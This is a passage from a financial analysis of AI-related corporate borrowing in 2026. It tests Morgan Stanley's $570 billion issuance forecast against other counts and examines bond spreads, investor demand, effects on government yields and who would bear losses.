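Three deals could account for $85 billion of June's total. Nvidia set out on 15 June to borrow $20 billion in its first debt sale since 2021, according to Axios' *AI debt boom ramps up with Nvidia bond sale*. It eventually raised $25 billion, as Farran reported. SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds, according to Webull's *Big tech tests bond market capacity* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The third deal was Apollo and Blackstone's $35 billion vehicle to buy chips for Anthropic. The $599 billion count covers some private debt, so it may include this deal.

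None of these borrowers was a hyperscaler. Nvidia's bonds count as AI-linked because of what it sells, and it didn't need the money to build data centres. Its expected capex for the fiscal year was only $7.95 billion, and it had $62.6 billion of cash at the end of the previous fiscal year.

The Nvidia sale is further evidence that Patkar's "close to $250 billion" did not include June issuance. Adding its $25 billion to the bank's end-of-May total gives $261 billion by 15 June, three days before the podcast.

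### Summer sales and the autumn lull

Amazon sold $25 billion of dollar bonds in July. That brought the total raised in that market by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia, Oracle and SpaceX to about $182 billion, compared with less than $13 billion a year earlier. The total equals the $107 billion that the four hyperscalers had raised by the end of May plus later sales of $25 billion each by Nvidia, SpaceX and Amazon, which supports $25 billion as the final size of Nvidia's sale.

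Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter, most of them probably before mid-August. By then Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds in 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Wealth Professional's *AI just sold more bonds in eight months* takes those figures from a Reuters report on data from LSEG, a financial data company.

After that, the three companies seem to have sold very little debt until the end of October, though the evidence is indirect. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026), an article by the head of North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, lists how much each hyperscaler had borrowed in 2026. The article appeared on 30 November, but its figure of $25 billion for Meta leaves out the bonds that Meta sold early that month, so the list probably stops in October. It gives Alphabet, Amazon and Meta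 a combined $204 billion, which is less than LSEG had already counted by mid-August. The two sources must differ a little in what they include, but large sales in September or October would probably have pushed Brill's total above LSEG's.

Very large deals also became rarer. Amazon's July sale was the seventh of the year in which a technology company raised at least $25 billion, by Bloomberg's count. On 27 October, 第一财经's *美国投资级债券发行规模势创年度纪录 AI支出激增推动企业加大举债* (2026) put the number of such deals in the US market at nine, one of them Skydance's borrowing for an acquisition. That leaves eight from technology companies, or one more in over three months. (The sales described here include only six by July, so the true increase may have been two.)

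The lull was mainly in hyperscaler bonds, and other companies kept borrowing. US investment-grade issuance for the year reached $1.76 trillion on 26 October, breaking the record set in 2020, according to Bloomberg data reported in *AI 투자에 美 회사채 발행 역대 최대...올해 1.76조 달러* (정, 2026).

At the end of October, Morgan Stanley expected a busy November after two volatile months. Matteo Benedetto, who co-heads its investment-grade syndicate desk for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, called November a window for companies to raise money early. 董 relayed the remark from a Bloomberg report in *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*.

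### Eight days of hyperscaler borrowing

The hyperscalers resumed issuing debt almost immediately. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that four companies raised $50 billion and €15 billion between 29 October and 5 November. At about $1.16 to the euro, the total is $67 billion.

Alphabet returned to the euro market on 2 November with a planned €6 billion sale. On the same day, Oracle began raising about $20 billion from shares and bonds, according to 金融界's *科技巨头继续密集“借钱”投AI* (2026). Meta then sold $15 billion of dollar bonds in five parts (Reuters, *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale*, 2026) and immediately began its first euro bond sale (Business Standard, *Meta kicks off first euro bond sale*, 2026). If Alphabet and Meta accounted for all of the €15 billion in euro bonds, Meta sold about €9 billion.

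The fourth company was probably Amazon. According to Brill, Microsoft was the only major hyperscaler that had sold no debt in 2026. Amazon also had a reason to borrow. In the third quarter it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, about $35 billion more than its operating cash flow of $42.4 billion.

Oracle's return is more surprising because in February it had not expected to sell any more debt in 2026. *In 5 Months, Big Tech Has Borrowed More* (Duprey, 2026) reports that by June it was planning to raise another $40 billion. Oracle's February statement was thus a poor guide to its issuance only nine months later. Its November fundraising also included shares, and if Moltzen counted them in the $67 billion, the four companies sold less debt than that.

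The table lists the main financings after May.

| Date (2026) | Borrower | Type of financing | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June | Nvidia | Dollar bonds | 25.0 |
| June | SpaceX | Dollar bonds | 25.0 |
| June | Apollo and Blackstone's chip vehicle | Financing secured on chips | 35.0 |
| July | Amazon | Dollar bonds | 25.0 |
| July–September | Alphabet | Notes | 28.7 |
| 29 October–5 November | Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and probably Amazon | Dollar and euro bonds, possibly some Oracle shares | About 67 |
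| Total | | | About 206 |

### No later figure from Morgan Stanley

The best test of the forecast would be a later figure from the data series Morgan Stanley used to make it, but the bank's last known public totals are the $236 billion for the end of May and Patkar's rounded $250 billion. Neither the bank's podcasts nor news reports of its research contain a known revision of the 2026 forecast.

On 21 August Morgan Stanley's Tirupattur said that sales of unsecured bonds had "accelerated sharply" over the summer, while data-centre ABS and CMBS had come to market more slowly. This fits the large sales by Nvidia, SpaceX, Amazon and Alphabet. His comment suggests that issuance was not falling well short of the forecast, but it is too vague to indicate whether the year's total would be closer to $500 billion or $650 billion.

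The forecast cannot be tested directly without a second reading. Other counts can show whether a total near $570 billion is plausible, though some are much better suited to this than others.

### Broad counts against the forecast

The $599 billion count is the closest substitute. It covers investment-grade debt, high-yield debt, leveraged loans and private debt, and most of it is from investment-grade borrowers. Its 2025 total is $226 billion and Morgan Stanley's may have been about $235 billion, so the two series were probably similar in size that year. A rise from $226 billion to $570 billion would also match the bank's prediction that issuance would "more than double".

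The count stood at $519 billion at the end of October, since $80 billion of the $599 billion came in November. It must have passed $570 billion during November, probably by the middle of the month, because much of that month's borrowing came in the first week.

One decision about which deals to count could erase the $29 billion lead over the forecast. If the count includes the $35 billion chip vehicle and Morgan Stanley left that deal out as private credit, the comparable total on 29 November was $564 billion. December sales would probably have covered the remaining $6 billion, but the result would be close. It is similarly unclear whether Morgan Stanley's definition covers SpaceX's $25 billion.

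The Federal Reserve's broader measure had passed $680 billion by October. Goldman Sachs's count reached $489 billion in the summer, according to The Global Treasurer's *What the $489B AI Debt Wave Means for Treasury Risk* (2026), which left it $81 billion short of $570 billion. Hyperscalers made up nearly 40% of Goldman's total but about two-thirds of Morgan Stanley's for January to May, so Goldman must include far more borrowing by other companies. Its total could therefore easily pass $570 billion in a year when Morgan Stanley's did not.

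Bloomberg's figures are lower. Hyperscalers and data-centre developers had sold close to $368 billion of investment-grade and junk bonds by late October, more than six times as much as a year earlier, according to 董. That total seems to leave out chipmakers and loans. EconoTimes gives the same $368 billion as an estimate for investment-grade bonds alone, which looks like a labelling error. Bloomberg separately put AI-related investment-grade borrowing at just over $300 billion at about the same time.

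### Counts that could not reach $570 billion

Several of the most widely quoted totals cover only a few companies. Fortune (2026) cites an S&P Global count of $225 billion by the end of July for hyperscalers and related companies such as Nvidia. LSEG's $220 billion covers just three borrowers. Neither count would have reached $570 billion by December even if AI borrowing had far exceeded Morgan Stanley's expectations, so their low totals are not evidence that the forecast failed.

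| Count | Latest date in 2026 | Total, $ billion | Share of $570 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, advanced computing | October | More than 680 | More than 119% |
| Unknown compiler, from 金融界 | 29 November | 599 | 105% |
| Goldman Sachs, AI-related debt | Early August | 489 | 86% |
| Bloomberg, hyperscalers and developers | 29 October | Nearly 368 | 65% |
| Five hyperscalers, from EconoTimes | Late November | 228 to 296 | 40–52% |
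| S&P Global, hyperscalers and related companies | End of July | 225 | 39% |
| LSEG, three hyperscalers | Mid-August | Almost 220 | 39% |

The range for the five hyperscalers is probably wide because the lower figure is a total from before the $67 billion of sales in the week around the start of November, and the higher figure is a total from after them. Brill's company figures add up to $229 billion, close to the bottom of the range. Adding the $67 billion gives $296 billion, the top.

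| Company | Sold by the end of May, $ billion | Brill's total, probably to October, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 57 | 99 |
| Alphabet | 52 | 80 |
| Meta | 25 | 25 |
| Oracle | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 159 | 229 |

Even before November's sales, Brill's narrow count was about $54 billion above Bank of America's March forecast for the five hyperscalers. The bank's analysts had underestimated borrowing by the companies whose debt is easiest to track, so Morgan Stanley's larger forecast was not obviously too high.

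### The pace after May

The clearest before-and-after measure is the six companies' total dollar bond sales, which rose from $107 billion at the end of May to $182 billion by mid-July. That increase of $75 billion in about six weeks is roughly $50 billion a month, slightly more than the forecast required from all borrowers in all currencies. But the period was unusually busy, and the lull soon followed.

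The $599 billion count covers a longer period but has no published figure for the end of May, so its pace after May depends on how much of the total came before June. The next table shows the pace for four possible amounts. Every row uses the count's figures of $115 billion for June and $599 billion by 29 November.

| Assumed sales in January–May, $ billion | June–29 November, $ billion a month | January–June, $ billion a month | July–29 November, $ billion a month |
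|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 70 | 49 | 61 |
| 210 | 65 | 54 | 55 |
| 240 | 60 | 59 | 49 |
| 270 | 55 | 64 | 43 |

Debt sales after May almost certainly ran ahead of the roughly $48 billion a month that the forecast required. The pace is above that level in every row of the table, and it would be lower only if the count had already passed about $311 billion by the end of May. Morgan Stanley's own total was $236 billion by then, and the two series seem to have been close in 2025.

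### Was the second half heavier?

Ajmera reported that the bank expected issuance to increase in the second half of the year. By 29 November it had probably not increased, although total sales were on track.

In the table above, average monthly sales are higher in the second half than in the first only if sales by the end of May were below about $212 billion. At $240 billion, the row nearest to Morgan Stanley's own figure, the monthly average falls from $59 billion in the first half to $49 billion in the second. The drop is due to June, when companies sold $115 billion in a surge that began a few weeks before the second half. The forecast had left little room for such a large June.

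This conclusion is less certain than the one about the overall pace. If the count was $200 billion at the end of May, for example, the second half was slightly heavier. A busy December would also add to the second half's total. Even if sales had slowed since June, $49 billion a month would still be a little higher than Morgan Stanley's average for January to May.

### Who supplied the increase

The hyperscalers did not borrow faster after May. Their listed sales averaged about $32 billion a month from January to May ($159 billion in total) and about $20 billion a month from June to November (about $121 billion in total). The second list is less complete and seems to omit some bonds, particularly Amazon's in foreign currencies, but adding $30 billion for missing deals would raise the average only to $25 billion a month.

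So other borrowers must have supplied the increase. Nvidia, SpaceX and the chip vehicle raised $85 billion in June alone, more than half as much as the hyperscalers had raised in the previous five months. Nvidia had not sold bonds for five years, and lending against chips on this scale was new. A forecaster looking only at the hyperscalers' past borrowing would have missed all three deals, though Morgan Stanley may have known some of them were coming.

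The high-yield market is harder to judge because Morgan Stanley, which expected another $20 billion of issuance by December, has not published the outcome. Tirupattur argued in August that higher funding costs would restrain former Bitcoin miners and weaker developers, while the largest hyperscalers would keep borrowing. In October investors sold CoreWeave's bonds heavily over worries about its growing debt. Weak high-yield issuance in the autumn would fit the bank's view.

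### Forecasts for 2027

Forecasts for 2027 can help test whether companies were still borrowing so much in November because they were raising money early for the next year. Hyperscalers would have had little reason to do that if they expected to need less money in 2027.

Most forecasts point the other way. Tirupattur expected the financing gap to widen. According to Brill, Invesco expects hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027. Brill thinks their borrowing needs could begin to fall in 2028. JPMorgan strategists expect investment-grade bonds to supply about $2.1 trillion for data centres over five years, an average of $420 billion a year, according to Webull, citing Bloomberg.

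Goldman Sachs reportedly forecasts $740 billion of issuance in 2027, but it is unclear what that figure covers. By early August, Goldman's 2026 count was running at almost $70 billion a month, an annual rate of more than $800 billion. If the forecast used the same definition, it would imply a fall in 2027, which would contradict the other forecasts. It more likely covers fewer borrowers or fewer types of debt.

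## Whether investors would buy this much debt

By one count, investors had bought about $600 billion of AI-linked debt by late November 2026, enough to meet the forecast. But they wanted higher returns as the year went on, at least from the companies that borrowed most. The risk to the forecast depended on how much higher those returns were and which borrowers the extra cost would deter.

### How heavy supply raises borrowing costs

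A corporate bond pays the yield on a government bond of similar maturity plus a spread, which investors measure in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. To attract buyers, a new bond usually has to yield slightly more than the same company's existing bonds, and this extra yield is called the new-issue concession. If a company's existing bonds trade at a spread of 80 basis points and it sells a new one at 90, the concession is 10 basis points.

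A large supply of new bonds can push up both numbers even if nobody expects a default. Many funds limit how much they lend to any one company. Suppose a $10 billion fund has a limit of 3%, or $300 million, and already owns $280 million of Meta's bonds. It can put only $20 million into Meta's next sale, however safe its managers think Meta is. Meta then has to sell to investors who had preferred other bonds, and they will want a higher yield.

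These limits may be looser than they look. The Financial Times' *It's not just SpaceX* reports that Barclays analysts think investors should consider Meta's $55 billion of bonds from the past year together with the $27 billion bond for the Hyperion campus. A fund that counts the Hyperion venture as a separate borrower can take on more exposure to Meta than its limit on Meta implies. That helps the market absorb the debt, but it leaves the fund less diversified.

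*Big tech, big debt* (Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues, 2026), a post on the European Central Bank's blog, describes two further effects. Investors who expect many more bonds to be issued may refuse to buy at current spreads because they think spreads will widen. As hyperscalers take up more of a bond index, funds that track the index have to buy more of their bonds and hold less of other issuers' bonds, which can raise borrowing costs for companies in unrelated industries.

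Some large investors were already waiting for lower prices. John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, thought even bonds that looked cheap would probably get cheaper, according to Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*. Brill wrote in November that Invesco was holding money back for the same reason. Credit strategists also complained that sales arriving with little warning are hard to plan for, Baird-Remba (2026) reported in October in *AI bond deluge tests credit market’s appetite*.

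### What 25 basis points cost

If a company has to pay 5.25% instead of 5% on $25 billion of bonds, it spends an extra $62.5 million a year on interest.

In August, Tirupattur said the hyperscalers' spending plans reflected a growing belief that AI investments could return more than 25% a year on invested capital. At 25%, $25 billion of data centres would earn $6.25 billion a year, a hundred times the extra interest. A company that believes this has almost no reason to cancel a project over a slightly wider spread.

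The 25% return is an expectation, though. If the return were 6% instead, the company would have $250 million a year left after paying 5% interest, and the extra 25 basis points would take a quarter of that.

Investors who already own the bonds have more at stake, so they have good reason to worry about the next sale even when the borrower doesn't. If yields rise by 25 basis points just after they buy, a ten-year bond paying 5% loses about 1.9% of its value and a 40-year bond about 4.1%. On $25 billion of bonds, that is a paper loss of roughly $480 million at ten years or $1 billion at 40.

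### The comparison with 1997–98

In June, Morgan Stanley thought that expected supply was driving prices and that the borrowers' finances were very strong. Patkar said investment-grade supply was up almost 25% from the previous year and that 2027 could bring another record.

The bank's base case for investment-grade debt was a period similar to 1997–98, when credit was starting to finance the business cycle. Spreads widened modestly then, and Patkar thought investment-grade bonds could again do worse than other risky assets. Spreads would still look very low by longer-run standards.

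This is a slightly odd precedent to offer as reassurance, because Russia's default and the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management widened spreads sharply in the autumn of 1998. The worst losses from the telecom boom came later, in 2001 and 2002. The comparison suggests that lenders can do tolerably well in the early years of a debt-financed boom, but it offers little evidence of how such a boom ends.

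In November 2025, Morgan Stanley had sounded more worried about the rest of the market, arguing that technology companies' borrowing could widen spreads for all borrowers, according to Bloomberg's *Big Tech’s AI Debt Wave Threatening to Swamp Credit Markets* (2025).

### Spreads widened mainly for the hyperscalers

A year later, that had not happened. Brill put investment-grade spreads in the high 70s (in basis points) at the end of November 2026 and saw no effect on the broader market. According to 樊, the Federal Reserve found in its November review that investment-grade spreads had changed little since its previous report and high-yield spreads had widened slightly. Both were still below their long-run medians.

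Tirupattur said on 21 August that hyperscalers' spreads had "widened meaningfully" over the summer, most of all on unsecured bonds. Spreads on data-centre ABS and CMBS widened much less. Queen had seen bonds from hyperscaler-type companies with AA or A ratings trade at levels more typical of BBB or even BB, a high-yield rating.

European investors drew the same distinction. Duquerroy and colleagues found that the euro spreads of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft had risen by 20 August, while other companies' spreads had stayed stable. On 6 November Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, told members of the European Parliament that large bond sales had raised the hyperscalers' borrowing costs in both dollars and euros. She said the effects on similar companies had been small and temporary (Lagarde 2026).

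A market average can hide a change like this. If companies that make up 5% of an index each pay 50 basis points more, the average spread rises by only 2.5 basis points. So Brill's figure is good evidence that other companies avoided the increase, but weak evidence of what the hyperscalers paid.

Order books give a rough idea of demand. The table divides peak orders by the amount sold for the main hyperscaler sales in dollars.

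| Sale | Amount, $ billion | Peak orders, $ billion | Orders per dollar sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, September 2025 | 18 | 88 | 4.9 |
| Meta, October 2025 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |
| Oracle, February 2026 | 25 | 129 | 5.2 |
| Alphabet, February 2026 | 20 | 103 | 5.2 |
| Amazon, March 2026 | 37 | 126 | 3.4 |
| Meta, April 2026 | 25 | 96 | 3.8 |

The ratio fell after February, although Amazon's was low partly because the company increased the size of the sale. None of these sales came close to failing. Investors often ask for more bonds than they want because they expect to receive only part of their order, so a ratio of 3.4 doesn't mean that Amazon could have borrowed three times as much.

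In the euro market, demand for hyperscaler bonds stayed strong until the middle of 2026 and then began to weaken, while orders for other borrowers' bonds held up. Duquerroy and colleagues thought the weakening was probably a return to normal as investors took account of the long-dated bonds still to be issued. Some European companies reportedly avoided selling bonds on the same days as a hyperscaler.

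The hyperscalers still had buyers around the start of November, when they raised about $67 billion in eight days. But a company can sell almost any amount of good-quality debt if it offers enough yield, so the concessions would be a better measure of how willing those buyers were than the size of the sales.

### Too much debt, or doubts about the borrowers?

Morgan Stanley's explanation in June was simply that there were a lot of bonds. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, disagreed in September. He looked at credit-default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults and so cost more when investors see greater risk. Their cost had risen for hyperscalers but not for banks, which issue more debt than any other industry. Chief Investment Officer quotes his conclusion that the market was repricing "hyperscaler credit fundamentals".

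The comparison with banks is inconclusive because investors are used to banks borrowing heavily, while the hyperscalers' borrowing rose suddenly and came from a handful of companies. Limits on lending to a single company would therefore affect hyperscalers much more than banks. An investor who has reached such a limit may also buy credit default swaps to reduce the risk, which would raise the swaps' price even if there were no new concerns about the company's finances.

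The milder widening in ABS and CMBS also fits both explanations. Developers sold these securities more gradually, so investors had less supply to absorb. The securities are also backed by working data centres, whereas an unsecured bond exposes its owner to the company's later decisions. Tirupattur gave both reasons in August, going slightly further than the bank did in June, when it emphasised supply.

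Some evidence suggests that investors cared about more than the number of bonds. Hyperscalers' euro spreads rose on news of higher capex as well as on announcements of new debt, and Duquerroy and colleagues also mention uncertainty about earnings. But higher capex means more bonds later, so the reaction to capex news could also reflect expected supply. Both explanations are probably partly right, and supply was probably the larger influence in the first half of the year.

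The companies' finances were still strong. Brill calculates that hyperscaler debt had grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while annual EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) had grown by $323 billion. That is only about $1.13 of new debt for each extra dollar of annual EBITDA. But EBITDA makes companies that buy a lot of chips look more profitable than they are, because it excludes the cost of the chips wearing out.

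### Who would borrow less

As Tirupattur argued in August, higher costs would restrain weaker hyperscalers, developers and former Bitcoin miners more than the largest hyperscalers, partly because the largest could accept a somewhat lower credit rating.

For example, a developer might build a $1 billion data centre with $800 million of debt and $200 million of its own money, and earn $90 million a year, or 9% of the cost, from rent after running costs.

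| Interest rate on the debt | Interest, $ million a year | Left for the developer, $ million a year | Return on its own money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 60 | 30 | 15% |
| 8.5% | 68 | 22 | 11% |
| 9.5% | 76 | 14 | 7% |

An increase of one percentage point in the interest rate cuts the developer's profit by more than a quarter. For a hyperscaler earning 25% on $25 billion of borrowed money, the same increase would cost $250 million a year, or 4% of what the investment earns.

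In June, these weaker borrowers accounted for only a small part of the debt issuance Morgan Stanley still expected. If none of the remaining $36 billion of high-yield and securitised debt in its estimates had been issued, the $570 billion forecast would have fallen by about 6%. The drop would have been somewhat larger if higher costs had also deterred Oracle or developers with investment-grade tenants from borrowing.

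Oracle is probably one of the weaker hyperscalers that Tirupattur had in mind. Brill cites its widening spreads as an example of how lenders react when they start to question a company's financing needs. Despite the wider spreads, Oracle returned to the market in November with both shares and bonds, though the spreads may have made selling shares more attractive.

Tirupattur said that higher costs were unlikely to slow the hyperscalers' "capital raising", but that includes more than bonds. A company can sell shares instead, as Alphabet did in June. It can also guarantee someone else's debt, a practice Tirupattur expected to grow as private lenders finance more chips. Data-centre spending would continue in either case, but the debt Morgan Stanley counts could be less than it forecast.

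Queen thought a company that expects to earn 30% to 50% on AI might not care about paying 50 or 100 basis points more to borrow. That indifference would also be mixed news for investors. When spreads widen, most borrowers sell fewer bonds, and the smaller supply helps prices recover. If hyperscalers keep selling regardless, spreads have to widen until they attract enough new buyers.

So the more serious threat to issuance in 2026 was a temporary market closure, when companies couldn't borrow at any price. War in the Middle East had briefly shut the US market in March. A long closure in November or December would have pushed billions of dollars of debt into 2027, even from companies willing to pay more.

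### Construction delays in high-yield deals

High-yield project bonds carry a construction risk that Alphabet's bonds do not. The borrower sells the bonds before the data centre is finished, and the tenant starts paying rent only when it is ready. If construction runs late, the borrower still owes interest. On $1 billion of debt at 9%, a six-month delay costs $45 million in interest, not counting any extra building costs.

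Campbell and Patkar say this risk is greatest in the first two to three years. Some tenants can also cancel the lease if the delay exceeds 180 days, which would leave bondholders with a claim on a late building that has no tenant.

Patkar thought tenants were unlikely to walk away because power is so scarce. A tenant that did would have to find another site with a grid connection, and would probably wait even longer. The bank therefore advised investors to treat price falls caused by delays as a chance to buy.

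The reasoning is sound while demand for computing exceeds supply. If demand fell, sites with power would be easier to find, and tenants would have more reason to leave. The right to cancel is therefore most dangerous in the same conditions that would hurt the rest of the AI debt market. A tenant could also threaten to leave to get a lower rent, which would cost bondholders money even if the tenant never cancelled.

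The first data centres from the 2025 deals were due in the second half of 2026, which is too recent to have tested the argument. If the 180 days run from the agreed delivery date, a tenant whose building was due on 1 July could not leave until 28 December, and one whose building was due on 1 October could not leave until the end of March 2027. It would therefore mean very little if there were few cancellations by early December.

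Investors' preferences are more informative for now. Brill reports that they increasingly want finished projects, stronger leases, more collateral and faster repayment. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) lists uncertainty about the pace of data-centre development among the causes of volatile asset prices. Neither source shows that a particular project was late, but lenders had clearly become less willing to accept the risk of delay without safeguards.

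### The effect on government bond yields

AI companies compete with governments for some investors' money. Pension funds and insurers can buy a 40-year Alphabet bond instead of a government bond. Governments may then have to offer higher yields too.

In August, US 30-year real yields (yields after expected inflation) were about 3%, near an 18-year high. British and German 10-year real yields were close to their highest in more than a decade. Reuters called hyperscaler borrowing a leading force behind the rise in real yields, according to Wealth Professional. Matt King, who founded the research firm Satori Insights, expected real yields to keep rising until they choked off the borrowing driving them up.

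Governments were borrowing far more. The US federal deficit was on course for $1.9 trillion in 2026, over three times Morgan Stanley's forecast for AI-linked debt worldwide. AI debt could still have had an effect out of proportion to its size, because the surge was newer and investors had long known about the deficit. But it would be surprising if AI borrowing were the main cause.

Central banks found only limited evidence that AI companies' demand for long-term funding had raised yields. Duquerroy and colleagues wrote that it had "reportedly" contributed to higher long-term real yields in the United States, but that there was no sign of this in the euro area. Lagarde repeated in November that the ECB saw no significant effect on euro-area government yields, and noted that investors there had recently increased their holdings of government bonds as well.

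Hyperscalers are still small borrowers in the European bond market. They had about €40 billion of euro bonds outstanding in August, slightly over 1% of the main corporate indices. But they accounted for 15% of the growth in euro-area investors' holdings of domestic euro-denominated corporate bonds in the year to March, so their share may grow.

The Bank of England thought AI investment might be raising real interest rates worldwide by increasing the demand for capital. In Britain, however, bond yields had risen mainly because investors expected the Bank to set higher interest rates, partly in response to energy prices. The term premium, the extra yield investors want for holding long bonds, had contributed less. Heavy issuance of long-term debt should raise yields mostly through the term premium, so these figures are evidence against a large effect in Britain.

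Higher government yields raise an AI company's borrowing costs, whatever the cause. If Treasury yields rise by half a percentage point and the spread stays the same, a new $25 billion bond costs $125 million more a year, twice the increase in the earlier example. Higher yields also attract buyers. Brill notes that investment-grade yields were near the 80th percentile of their range over the past decade, which helped support demand even though spreads were low.

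### Who could bear the losses

*Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt* (Ma, February 2026) described the Federal Reserve's economists as not yet very concerned about the borrowing. In a survey for the Fed's November *Financial Stability Report*, 20 of 23 market contacts named AI as a major risk to the financial system, up from 10 of 20 in the spring. They were also worried about share prices and cyberattacks, so the survey doesn't measure concern about AI debt alone.

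The Fed is concerned about the chain of leases and guarantees that lets weak companies borrow by relying on the credit of strong ones. According to Lichtenberg, high-yield funds, life insurers, private-debt vehicles and business development companies (funds that lend mostly to smaller firms) hold the riskier debt.

If demand for AI disappoints, the large companies may absorb some of the weaker ones' losses. That would protect the lenders, but it means the large companies are more exposed than their balance sheets suggest, according to EconoTimes's report on the Fed's review. Investors who can't see where the losses will fall may sell everything connected with AI. Fed governor Michael Barr warned that this kind of opacity can make sell-offs worse.

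Some holders were already under pressure. The Fed found that share prices of business development companies had fallen, and that funds were limiting withdrawals as investors took out more than they put in, according to 樊. Borrowing by the largest life insurers was high by historical standards.

The largest US banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to this part of the economy, but that included lending to big technology companies and utilities, most of which would survive a fall in AI spending. The Fed considered the banking system sound. The ECB judged that euro-area banks had no material exposure to a correction in AI assets, though they could suffer through their links to funds and other lenders.

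The Fed compares the data-centre boom with the broadband boom of the late 1990s and expects investment in data centres to exceed the earlier boom's pace soon. Many telecom companies borrowed to build networks before they had enough customers, and went bankrupt when revenue fell short. The hyperscalers are in a much better position because they have strong cash flows, though the Fed adds that these cash flows limited their need for debt only until 2026.

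*European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the ECB went further, drawing these parallels because AI companies had shifted so quickly to debt. AI-linked debt resembles subprime mostly in its use of separate vehicles and guarantees that make risk hard to trace. But the borrowers are very different, since Alphabet and Amazon are among the most profitable companies in the world.

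Ally Betancourt, head of US credit strategy at J.P. Morgan Private Bank, thinks the worries about credit quality may be overblown. Most of the debt comes from investment-grade companies with low debt and rising earnings, according to *Chief Investment Officer*. JPMorgan earns fees from selling such bonds, but the point about the borrowers is hard to dispute. Brill reports a projection that hyperscaler EBITDA will grow 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, more than doubling over that period.

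Long maturities help as well. The owner of an Alphabet bond due in 2066 can sell it but can't demand early repayment, so a panic would lower the bond's price without draining the company's cash. In 2008, by contrast, many financial firms failed because they depended on short-term loans that lenders refused to renew.

The weakest borrowers have much less of this protection. Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025) reports that construction loans from the boom will need refinancing in three to five years, when credit may be harder to get. The same article quotes Howard Marks, a co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree, as saying that a glut could make some data centres uneconomic and bankrupt their owners.

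A slump would also affect companies that have sold no AI debt. Brill points out that AI spending supports banks, utilities and industrial companies, and that nobody really knows how creditworthy they would look without it. Lagarde thinks a slump would probably reach Europe mainly through a fall in share prices, because investors there still own little AI debt.
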